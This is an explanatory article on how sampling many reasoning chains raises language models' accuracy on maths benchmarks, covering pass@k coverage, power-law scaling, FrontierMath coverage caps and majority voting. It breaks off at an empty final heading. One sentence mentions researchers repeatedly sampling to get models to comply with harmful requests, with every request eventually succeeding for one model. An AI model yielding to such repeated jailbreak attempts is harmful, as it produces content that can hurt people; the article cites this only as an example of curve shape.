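# Sampling many reasoning chains: how it raises language models' accuracy on hard mathematics, and where the gains stop

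## What it means to sample a model many times

Repeated sampling is a way to get more accurate answers from a large language model (a program that writes text by predicting what comes next) without training it further. A system gives the model the same problem several times, collects a separate worked solution from each attempt, and returns one answer from the collection. Researchers call this parallel test-time scaling because the attempts are independent of one another and the extra computation, called inference compute, is used for answering rather than training.

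Sampling a model many times solves a problem only if at least one attempt reaches the correct answer and the system returns that answer without being told which attempt was right. Published figures vary in which of these two steps they measure, and the results can differ widely.

### How a chain comes about

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the problem and everything it has written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z$. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

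$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker. The whole text, from the first line to the final answer, is a reasoning chain, or sample.

The temperature, $T$, sets how strongly sampling favours the top-scoring token. Suppose three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Every attempt would then come out more or less the same, so sampling eight times would be no better than sampling once.

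A chain for a hard problem can run to thousands of tokens, so even a small chance of choosing a different token at each step makes two chains likely to diverge. If a model had a 99.9% chance at each step of repeating the token it chose last time, a second chain would match the first for a thousand tokens only 37% of the time. Most differences affect only the wording, but occasionally one changes the mathematics, as when the model splits a count into cases where it had earlier used a formula, or drops a minus sign. Voting and the other parallel methods depend on this randomness in the choice of tokens, as *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) points out. Experimental models that reason in continuous numbers instead of tokens lack it and need another source of variety.

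The chains are independent only in the sense that the model generates each one without access to the others. They all come from the same model, so a strong misconception in the model will appear in most of them.

### Reading off the answer

To score a chain, a program has to find the chain's final answer and compare it with the reference answer. For *MathArena*, a platform that tests models on newly published competitions, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) asked models to put the final answer inside a LaTeX box. A parser turned the contents into a symbolic expression, and an algebra library checked whether that expression equalled the reference answer, so that 1/2 and 0.5 counted as the same.

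*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its answer in the box, however detailed the prompt, so the team had to add a follow-up request for a properly formatted answer. They also used a second language model to judge whether answers were equivalent, and it disagreed with the parser on fewer than 1% of answers. Since August 2026 they have used only the judge. On older versions of one of their benchmarks, it agreed with the true label 99.65% of the time.

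A system that samples many times uses this equality test both to group the answers for a vote and to grade the returned answer. If the test treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different, it splits the votes for a correct answer between two groups.

The test also checks only the final answer, so a chain that reaches the right number by bad reasoning or a guess counts as correct. This matters little for a single attempt, because if answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a random guess is right one time in a thousand. But eight random guesses include the right answer 0.8% of the time, and a thousand include it 63% of the time. So when a model is reported to have solved a problem once in a very large pool of chains, that chain may contain a lucky guess rather than a valid solution.

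### Eight answers to one problem

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1000 that are divisible by 6 or by 10, but not by both. There are 166 multiples of 6 and 100 multiples of 10. The 33 multiples of 30 belong to both groups, so subtracting 33 from each leaves 133 + 67 = 200. A hasty solver who subtracts the 33 only once gets 233.

Suppose a model attempts the problem eight times and its chains end in 233, 200, 233, 234, 200, 233, 200 and 233. (The 234 comes from taking 60, and not 30, as the smallest common multiple.)

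Three of the eight chains are correct, so a system that sampled only one chain would be right about 37.5% of the time. The average of this rate over all the problems in a benchmark is the *single-sample accuracy*. *Coverage*, which many papers write as pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct, so this problem counts as fully covered at k = 8. The system must still choose one answer to return. Under *majority voting* (also called self-consistency), it returns the most frequent answer, even if that answer has under half the votes. Here it returns the wrong answer, 233, which has four votes to three for 200. A selector that checked the solutions and detected the faulty subtraction would have returned 200.

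*Selected accuracy* is the share of problems on which the returned answer is correct. Three more invented problems make a tiny benchmark:

| Problem | Correct chains out of 8 | Covered? | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (above) | 3 | yes | wrong, four votes to three |
| B | 6 | yes | correct |
| C | 2 | yes | correct: the six wrong answers all differ |
| D | 0 | no | wrong |

Single-sample accuracy is 11/32, or 34%. Coverage at eight samples is 75%. Selected accuracy under voting is 50%, which leaves a *selection gap* (coverage minus selected accuracy) of 25 points. Selected accuracy cannot exceed coverage if the system returns one of the answers it sampled, but it can fall below single-sample accuracy. Voting got problem A wrong, where a single sample had a 37.5% chance of being correct, and got problem C right, where that chance was 25%.

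Published reports differ in which of these numbers they give. Balunovic and colleagues ran each model four times per problem and averaged the results without voting, so their scores are single-sample accuracies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, which tests software reverse engineering rather than mathematics. The second figure is coverage, and achieving it in practice requires a way to tell which of the four attempts worked.

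### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on sampling comes from a few problem sets. GSM8K (2021) contains grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic and have whole-number answers. MATH (2021) contains high-school competition problems whose answers may also be fractions or algebraic expressions. Sampling studies often use MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set, because it keeps the number of chains manageable. Even with this subset, sampling 64 chains per problem produces 32,000 chains. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues described GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated.

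The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the US national olympiad, is a step up in difficulty. It has 30 problems a year across two papers, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is harder still for people, and its answers can be any exact expression. On the 2025 editions, the top 1% of human entrants scored 84.4% on AIME and 66.8% on HMMT, while GPT-5 scored 95.0% and 88.3% in tests by Balunovic and colleagues. GPT-5.5 reached 97% on both 2026 editions, and Dekoninck and colleagues retired them from their active suite. They still consider such sets useful for testing smaller models and for measuring how much a new method improves results, which is roughly how sampling research uses them.

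AIME results call for caution for two reasons. Balunovic and colleagues found that many models scored 10 to 20 points better on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results would predict, a strong sign that the older problems had leaked into training data. More attempts help little when a model has memorized the answer. The exam is also short, so scores are noisy. The same team treats each answer as a coin flip with probability $p$ of being correct, so accuracy over $N$ answers has variance $p(1-p)/N$. For a model near 95%, with four attempts at each of 30 problems, the 95% confidence interval is about four points either way, so a two-point gain on one year's AIME is weak evidence that a method helps.

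The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) contests differ in that they limit how much computing entrants can use. They run on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, with whole-number answers and problems at roughly national-olympiad level and above. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an announcement from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), reports over 4,000 teams and more than $2.5 million in prizes this year. *Math Test?*, NVIDIA's account of its team's win in an earlier round, reports that a scored run on 50 problems took about five hours, or six minutes a problem. The strongest commercial models cannot enter, so the scores lag behind the frontier. Partway through the third contest, in December 2025, the leading entry had scored 38 out of 50, according to *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), a post on a forum for users of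 the proof language Lean.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, commissioned several hundred unpublished problems from mathematicians for FrontierMath, a benchmark meant to last longer than earlier ones. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* places the first three tiers between undergraduate and advanced graduate level and the fourth at research level. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression. It may run code and use up to a million tokens before submitting, so a single sample can be a long working session.

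In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported coverage of 57%, the share of problems solved at least once across many models and runs. When Epoch estimated how many problems were out of reach, it allowed for errors in perhaps 10% of them, but the review it finished in June 2026 addressed errors in 42%. If a problem's answer key is wrong, correct chains are marked wrong no matter how many a system samples, so older coverage figures on this benchmark are unreliable.

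Models soon scored highly on the corrected version. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was below 10% on Tier 4 as recently as early 2026. OpenAI now reports Tier 4 scores of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, but Anthropic's scores also rose steeply.

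Leading models have nearly solved every fixed-answer set in this list that they can enter. The remaining tests are harder ones built to replace these sets, such as the 68 open Erdős problems that Epoch AI's *AI in math* announced in September 2026, which require a formal proof. Studies of sampling rely on smaller or older models partly because those models' scores still have room to improve.

### One long chain or many short ones

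Another way to use more computation on a problem is to let the model think for longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) calls this the sequential approach and sampling many chains the parallel approach. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024, are trained to think for longer. Within one long chain, they try an approach, check it, abandon it and start again. The effect on competition mathematics was large. Balunovic and colleagues found that models released before September 2024, including GPT-4o, scored under 10% on HMMT 2025.

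*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method for making a model reason longer in a single chain. The method blocks the marker that ends the model's thinking and appends the word "Wait", after which the model continues and often reconsiders. Later steps in a long chain can build on earlier ones and repair them, which separate samples cannot do. But a long chain can also carry an early mistake to the end, and it takes longer to finish than samples run in parallel.

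Studies disagree on whether a fixed budget is better spent on parallel samples or on refining earlier attempts in sequence. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared the two at equal token budgets on five open models and three benchmarks, and found that sequential refinement beat parallel voting in 95.6% of configurations. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) concludes from the literature that, beyond a certain point, one long chain does worse than parallel sampling with the same budget. Both findings can be true if that point lies beyond the budgets that Sharma and Chopra tested.

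A reasoning model already does, within one chain, some of the checking that used to come from drawing many samples, so gains measured on older models may not carry over. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tests this by running the same models with and without a reasoning chain, keeping the prompt, sampling settings and grader fixed. Over 74,944 samples, it reports that going from one sample to eight "appears" to help three times as much without the chain as with it. The hedge is sensible because whichever condition starts out more accurate has less room to improve. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) finds that the gains from voting flatten early on modern models and sometimes reverse, and attributes this to how many problems these models now solve reliably in one pass.

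On those problems, eight chains take eight times as much compute as one and return the same answer. Sampling helps more when a model solves a problem on some attempts and fails on others, and frontier models have had problems like that too. When Epoch AI placed competition problems on a single difficulty scale, the public models of the GPT-5 generation solved over 95% of those rated 5 or below. GPT-5 solved a little over two thirds of those rated 6 to 7, and Epoch attributed the remaining gap to reliability.

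## How often a correct solution appears as samples grow

How much extra samples help on a problem depends on how often the model solves it in a single attempt. Write $p$ for that probability. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so if the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

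If each sample independently solves a problem with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ samples is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.1$, that is 57% for eight samples and 97% for 32. Each extra sample multiplies the chance that every sample fails by $1-p$, so that chance falls exponentially with $k$. When $p$ is small, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-pk}$, so $1/p$ samples contain a correct solution about 63% of the time, and $3/p$ samples about 95% of the time. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts needs around 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of at least one correct solution.

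The formula holds only if $p$ stays the same from one attempt to the next. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this excludes methods in which the model reads its earlier attempts and revises them. For separate samples from a fixed prompt, the formula seems to be a very good approximation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked it on a public log in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, made 256 attempts at each MATH-500 problem in each of five runs. They found that success on a problem clustered by run with a strength of 0.0007, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means that a run gets the problem right every time or never.

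### Problems of unequal difficulty

A benchmark mixes problems with different success rates. Its coverage is the average of the single-problem formula over all $M$ problems:

$$\text{coverage}(k) = 1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1-p_i)^k$$

Putting the benchmark's single-sample accuracy into the formula for one problem, instead of computing the sum, gives an answer that is too high, sometimes by a lot. The table compares three invented benchmarks on which a model's single-sample accuracy is exactly 10%. The last column uses a smooth spread of difficulties in which very hard problems are common (a beta distribution, explained below).

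| Samples per problem | Every problem has p = 0.1 | Half have p = 0.2, half p = 0 | Smooth spread, mean p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 16% |
| 8 | 57% | 42% | 31% |
| 32 | 97% | 50% | 47% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 50% | 73% |

On the second benchmark, the model solves practically every problem in the solvable half within 32 samples, and coverage then stays at 50% however many more it draws. Coverage on the third benchmark is still lower at 32 samples but much higher at 1,024, because the model has some chance of solving every problem in it. Results at a few dozen samples therefore do not show which benchmark's coverage can still rise more.

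Bay and Yearick prove that the equal-difficulty formula is always an upper bound on real coverage, which reaches it only when every problem has the same $p$. This is because $(1-p)^k$ curves upwards as a function of $p$, so the average failure rate is higher than the failure rate at the average $p$. Spreading the values of $p$ further apart around the same mean can only widen the shortfall. They also show that if a share $\pi_0$ of the problems has $p = 0$, coverage tends to $1-\pi_0$ as $k$ grows.

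The effect is visible with as few as two samples. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro over 48 research-level problems, each of which solved six. Had the problems been equally hard for the model, the two runs would have had fewer than one solved problem in common on average, and together they would have covered about 11. They covered eight, so four problems came out right both times. (One run used the web app and the other Epoch's own test software, which may have added some variety.)

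*Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (Cheng, 2026) reports the same pattern in a small experimental model, with 638 million parameters, that refines a whole solution at once instead of writing it token by token. Going from one sample to eight raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, from 32.4% to 53.8% on MATH-500 and from 69.0% to 80.8% on GSM8K. If every problem in each benchmark had been equally hard for the model, eight samples would have covered 96% of MATH-500 and nearly 100% of GSM8K.

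### Reading coverage off a pool of samples

The obvious way to measure coverage at $k$ is to draw $k$ samples, see whether any is correct, and repeat the whole exercise until the average settles. One larger pool does the same job more cheaply. Suppose a model has answered problem $i$ a total of $N$ times and $C_i$ of the answers are correct. The estimator then counts all the ways of picking $k$ samples from the pool and finds the share that contain no correct one:

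$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1-\frac{\binom{N-C_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right)$$

The counting problem in the previous section had three correct chains out of eight. There are 70 ways to pick four chains from eight, and five of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@4 is 65/70, or 93%. Putting the observed rate of 3/8 into $1-(1-p)^4$ gives 85%. This shortcut underestimates pass@4 on average, because the observed rate varies by chance from pool to pool and $(1-p)^4$ curves upward, so the variation raises the average estimated chance of failure. The counting estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many pools equals the true value.

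Kazdan and colleagues note that this estimator of pass@$k$ is defined only for $k$ up to the number of samples drawn, so 100 samples can't be used to estimate pass@1,000 directly. It also gives zero at every $k$ for a problem with no correct samples, whether the true $p$ is zero or just small.

### Ten thousand samples per problem

Most later work builds on a measurement by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Monkeys*. They took 128 random problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, and had two open Meta models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, answer each problem 10,000 times. They changed nothing between attempts, so the answers varied only because tokens were chosen at random.

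On MATH, the 8B model's coverage was 82.9% at 100 samples and 98.44% (126 of 128 problems) at 10,000. Bay and Yearick reanalyzed the released samples and found a single-sample accuracy of 27%. If all the problems were equally hard, 22 samples would have been enough to cover 99.9% of them. The 70B model started at 48% and also ended at 98%. The methods Brown and colleagues tried for picking a correct answer improved by less than a percentage point between 100 and 10,000 samples.

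On GSM8K, coverage reached about 100% for both models. For one problem, none of the 70B model's 10,000 attempts matched the answer in the key, but that answer turned out to be wrong.

To check for lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the 8B model's chains that had reached the keyed answer on GSM8K. The reasoning was valid in 96 of them and faulty in six, and the other three belonged to the problem with the wrong key. Even on problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time, 11 of the 12 chains with a correct key used valid reasoning. This is good evidence that few of the successes on GSM8K were lucky, but weaker evidence for anything else. Brown and colleagues also report that Pythia-160M, a tiny model with no training in following instructions, went from 0.27% on MATH with one sample to 57% with 10,000. They did not check Pythia's chains, and MATH answers are often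 small whole numbers, so some of that 57% may well be luck.

Drawing more samples does not help on every task. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems where a solution must pass a series of tests, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. Their success rates were effectively zero, and more sampling at any realistic scale would not have changed this.

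Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of samples and found that the curves for models from the same family had similar slopes and differed mainly by a sideways shift. A weak model and a strong one therefore need about the same multiple of samples to go from 40% to 60% coverage, for example, although the weak model needs more samples to reach 40%.

### Why the curve follows a power law

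Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula fits most of their coverage curves, where $c$ is coverage and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and benchmark:

$$\log c \approx -a\,k^{-b}$$

When coverage is high, $-\log c$ is almost equal to $1-c$, the share of problems still unsolved, so the formula is roughly a power law for that share. Each doubling of the samples removes about the same fraction of the remaining problems. For the 8B model on MATH, the unsolved share fell from 17.1% at 100 samples to 1.6% at 10,000. From those two points alone, $b$ is about a half, so halving the unsolved share takes roughly four times as many samples. The formula fits less closely than the scaling laws for training do, and Brown and colleagues single out formal proofs by the 8B model as a clear departure from it.

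The power law is puzzling because the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially, which is far faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used Brown's data for the Pythia models on MATH to confirm that each problem follows the exponential curve while the benchmark average follows the power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the power law by the distribution of success rates among the hardest problems. After $k$ samples, a model has almost certainly solved the problems whose success rate per sample, $p$, is well above $1/k$, and almost certainly not solved those whose $p$ is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with $p$ below $1/k$. If the share of problems with $p$ below a small threshold $t$ is proportional to $t^b$, the unsolved share is proportional to $k^{-b}$, which is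 the power law. They prove that, for large $k$, coverage follows a power law with exponent $b$ if the density of success rates behaves like $p^{b-1}$ near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does, so easy problems don't affect the exponent.

Bay and Yearick work through a specific case. They let the success rates follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with density

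$$f(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A small $\alpha$ means many very hard problems. The expected unsolved share is the average of $(1-p)^k$ over this distribution. Multiplying the density by $(1-p)^k$ only raises the exponent of $(1-p)$ from $\beta-1$ to $\beta+k-1$, so the integral is another beta constant:

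$$1-\text{coverage}(k) = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the approximation holds for large $k$. Halving the unsolved share takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many samples. The last column of the table of invented benchmarks uses $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1.8$, so each halving takes 32 times as many samples. The unsolved share is 53% at 32 samples, 27% at 1,024 and about 13% at 32,768.

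Not every benchmark has the mix of difficulties that produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a case outside mathematics, in which researchers repeatedly tried to get models to comply with harmful requests. For one model, every request succeeded within the budget. There was no tail of nearly impossible requests, and the curve rose faster than any power law. Coverage departs from a power law in the opposite direction when some problems have $p$ equal to zero, because it then levels off below 100%.

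Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the power law turns up so often because benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varying difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to write about a striking pattern than about its absence. If they are right, the exponent measured on one benchmark is little help in predicting the exponent on another.

### Forecasting beyond the samples drawn

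Many studies estimate coverage at a thousand or ten thousand samples from a far smaller pool. They plot the unsolved share, or a similar quantity, on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues list several faults in this method. The points on the line all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. The most damaging fault is that the curve may follow a power law only at large sample counts $k$. Suppose the unsolved share is $0.8/k + 0.1/k^{0.1}$. The first term dominates early on, so a straight line through the values at 1 and 10 samples predicts that about 0.1% of problems will be unsolved at 10,000, when the true figure is 4%.

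Kazdan and colleagues instead model how success rates vary across problems. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts of correct answers most probable, and calculate coverage at any $k$ from the fitted distribution. The method can handle problems with no correct samples because it uses the counts directly and never assigns a problem a rate of exactly zero. When they compared forecasts from small sampling budgets with 10,000 real samples per problem, the forecasts were as good as or better than those of earlier methods for every model and budget they tried.

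They also recommend spending more of the samples on problems the model has not yet solved, since those determine the tail. This helped a great deal on synthetic data with a few very hard problems, but on real data they could not separate its benefit from that of the better fit.

A smooth beta distribution puts no problems at exactly $p = 0$, so its forecast always approaches 100% as samples grow. It is therefore reasonable for estimating the gain from 100 to 1,000 samples, but poorly suited to testing whether a cap exists.

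### Thirty-two runs on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) tested whether coverage, the share of problems solved in at least one attempt, has a cap. Some earlier results had suggested that coverage grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, which, taken literally, would eventually bring any benchmark to 100%. In October 2025 the best score on a single run of FrontierMath's first three tiers was 29%. Epoch ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems 32 times, with ten times its usual token allowance. A software bug made the runs use the model's medium reasoning setting instead of the high one Epoch intended, but the two settings differed by only two points in a standard run.

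| Runs | Coverage | Gain from the last doubling | Share of the remaining problems that the doubling solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points | 8% |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points | 7% |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points | 5% |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points | 4% |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points | 3% |

The values in the third column and the last column, which is calculated here from Epoch's figures, shrink at every step, as expected if many of the problems have a success rate at or very near zero. Logarithmic growth would make the third column constant, and a power law would bring the last column to a constant value.

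The gain shrank by about one point with each doubling of the number of runs. Extending that trend, Epoch expected 64 runs to add another half a point and further runs to add nothing, and it estimated that GPT-5's cap was below 50%. As a check, it picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed.

Making 132 attempts at each of ten problems is enough to rule out a large number of unsolved problems that GPT-5 would solve one time in 50, but not to distinguish an impossible problem from a very unlikely one. In Epoch's example, a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The model would succeed on average once in 1,024 attempts and need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. Epoch also concedes that very slow growth without limit would fit the data. The 50% figure is best read as an estimate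 of what a few more doublings of the number of attempts would achieve.

Next, Epoch pooled all 127 of its runs, including runs by other companies' models. Together, they solved 165 of the 290 problems, the 57% mentioned in the previous section. Epoch sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved by at least two groups. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other group solved. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system and the only one in the pool with a web search tool, solved 14 such problems.

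To estimate this pool's limit, Epoch started from 57% and added about seven points, the combined gain that the trends predicted from further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It had no trend for the other models, so it assumed they could add as much as ChatGPT Agent, another six points. It also assumed that none of these gains would overlap, so the rounded total of 70% is a generous estimate.

### How the cap moved

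Within a year, newer models were scoring far above what Epoch AI had expected all the October 2025 models to reach together with unlimited attempts. Epoch's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives 40.7% as the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, and Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* gives 94% by September 2026.

Part of the rise came from repairs to the benchmark. In the June 2026 update, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 12 others. In a coverage curve, a problem with a wrong answer key looks the same as one that is too hard, so wrong keys may explain some of the apparent cap in October 2025. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page on a news aggregator, reports Epoch's statement that the corrections raised scores and left the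 ranking of models broadly similar.

The repairs cannot explain all of the gains on Tier 4. By October 2025, models had solved nine of its 48 private problems across all their runs combined, leaving 39 unsolved. Epoch later corrected or removed 19 Tier 4 problems. Even if all 19 were among the 39, there were at least 20 sound problems that no model had solved. GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the corrected tier, so it now solves nearly all of them.

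A coverage cap is therefore specific to a given set of models. The success rate $p$ depends on both the model and the problem, so a better model can have a rate well above zero on a problem where the old model's rate was zero. If training raises $p$ from zero to 0.05, 60 samples from the new model will contain a correct solution about 95% of the time.

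## Majority voting and what it gains

Majority voting returns the most common final answer among the sampled chains. It needs no extra training or second model, and it ignores everything in a chain except the final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed it for language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), and most later work on selecting answers uses it as the baseline.

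### The procedure

A voting system works in five steps:

1. It samples the model $k$ times on the same problem, at a temperature above zero.
2. It extracts the final answer from each chain. The parser that Wang and colleagues used takes the first number after the words "The answer is".
3. It merges answers that are mathematically equal.
4. It counts the chains in each group.
5. It returns the answer of the largest group and breaks any tie by a fixed rule.

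If the extracted answers are $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the returned answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if chain $i$ ended in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise.

Some chains never state a readable answer. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) drop these chains before counting the votes, which they note helps some of the weaker models.

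Merging equivalent answers takes more work than counting votes. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes an equality test for Minerva, a family of Google models trained on mathematical text. The test strips units, dollar signs and the commas in large numbers, then compares the answers with an algebra library. It treats them as different if the comparison takes more than five seconds. The algebra step raised measured accuracy on MATH by about one point. A missed match can also make a correct answer lose the vote. If five chains end in $1/\sqrt{3}$ and four in the equal $\sqrt{3}/3$, and the test fails to match them, six chains that agree on a wrong answer will win.

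Papers also differ in how they treat ties. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Feng, Alonso and Odonnat, 2025) breaks them at random, while *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) counts them as errors. With few votes, this choice can change the result a lot. Suppose eight chains vote between two answers and each chain is independently right with probability 0.6. They split four to four 23% of the time. The vote is right 71% of the time if ties are broken at random and 59% if they count as errors. Seven chains would also be right 71% of the time, so with random tie-breaking the eighth chain does not improve accuracy.

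### Why the most common answer tends to be right

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority of jurors is more reliable than a single juror. Take a problem with only two possible answers, and let each chain be right with probability $p$, independently of the others. For an odd number of votes $k$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

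At $p = 0.6$, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time with three votes, 68.3% with five, 75.3% with 11 and 84.6% with 25, and its accuracy approaches 100% as more votes are added. When $p$ is below one half, adding votes lowers accuracy. At $p = 0.4$, a majority of 25 votes is right only 15.4% of the time. When $p$ is exactly one half, voting does not change accuracy.

The theorem assumes independent votes, but real jurors hear the same speeches and talk to each other. Chains share only the model's misconceptions, which $p$ already accounts for. If most chains make the same mistake on a problem, $p$ is below one half for that problem, and adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

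As with coverage, a benchmark's average accuracy cannot be used as $p$ in the formula. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half of a set of two-answer problems and 25% of the time on the other half. Its single-sample accuracy is 60%, but with many votes it gets the first half right and the second half wrong, so its accuracy falls to 50%.

Voting works better on competition problems than in this two-answer case, because they allow far more answers, and the correct one only has to be more common than the most common wrong one. The table shows how often the correct answer wins when each chain has a 30% chance of reaching it. The three invented cases differ only in how the other 70% of chains are spread across wrong answers. Ties are broken at random.

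| Where the wrong chains end up | 1 vote | 8 votes | 40 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the same wrong answer | 30% | 13% | under 1% |
| Spread evenly over seven wrong answers | 30% | 52% | about 92% |
| No two on the same wrong answer | 30% | 77% | almost 100% |

Single-sample accuracy is the same in every row, and so is coverage. The gain from voting depends entirely on whether the errors scatter.

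Lewkowycz and colleagues argue intuitively that wrong answers should differ from one another because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and few ways to get it right. A slip in the third line of a long calculation and a slip in the tenth usually lead to different numbers. This reasoning fails when a problem has one tempting mistake, as in the earlier counting example.

Feng and colleagues found that more votes steadily reduced the error on free-response questions, but on multiple-choice questions the error often fell and then rose, or rose and then fell. They suspect that wrong chains agree with each other more often when there are only a few options to choose from. Results from multiple-choice tests are therefore a poor guide to what voting does for mathematics.

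### The first results

Wang and colleagues tested majority voting on language models from 2020 to 2022, using 40 samples per problem and averaging results over ten runs. On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of two models by 17.9 points: Google's PaLM-540B went from 56.5% to 74.4%, and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. Weaker models gained much less. LaMDA-137B went from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3%. The gain is small for models that nearly always fail, because they reach the correct answer too rarely for it to win the vote, and for models that nearly always succeed, because they have little room to improve.

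The team also found that the share of chains agreeing on the most common answer correlates closely with accuracy. A narrow win suggests that the answer may be wrong, and later methods use the level of agreement to decide when to stop sampling.

The baselines in these comparisons come from greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token, and not from a random sample. On MATH, Lewkowycz and colleagues found that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 26.5% with greedy decoding, 21.8% with one sample at temperature 0.6, and 42.0% with voting. Voting gained 15.5 points over greedy decoding and 20.2 over a single sample. Most recent studies use the average random sample as the baseline, which makes their gains look larger than those from 2022.

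With the algebra step included, voting raised the accuracy of all three Minerva models on MATH. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 14.1% to 25.4% and the 62-billion-parameter model from 27.6% to 43.4%, both with 256 samples. The 540-billion-parameter model went from 33.6% to 50.3% with 64 samples. On GSM8K, it went from 58.8% to 78.5%.

Voting reached 97% of its final accuracy by 64 samples on MATH and by 16 on GSM8K, while coverage kept rising. At 256 samples the 62-billion-parameter model had 84.5% coverage, almost twice its voting score. Some of the extra successes came from chains that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, but the team estimated that coverage without them was still above 68%. Such chains rarely affect a vote, because a single correct answer does not win.

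### What recent models gain

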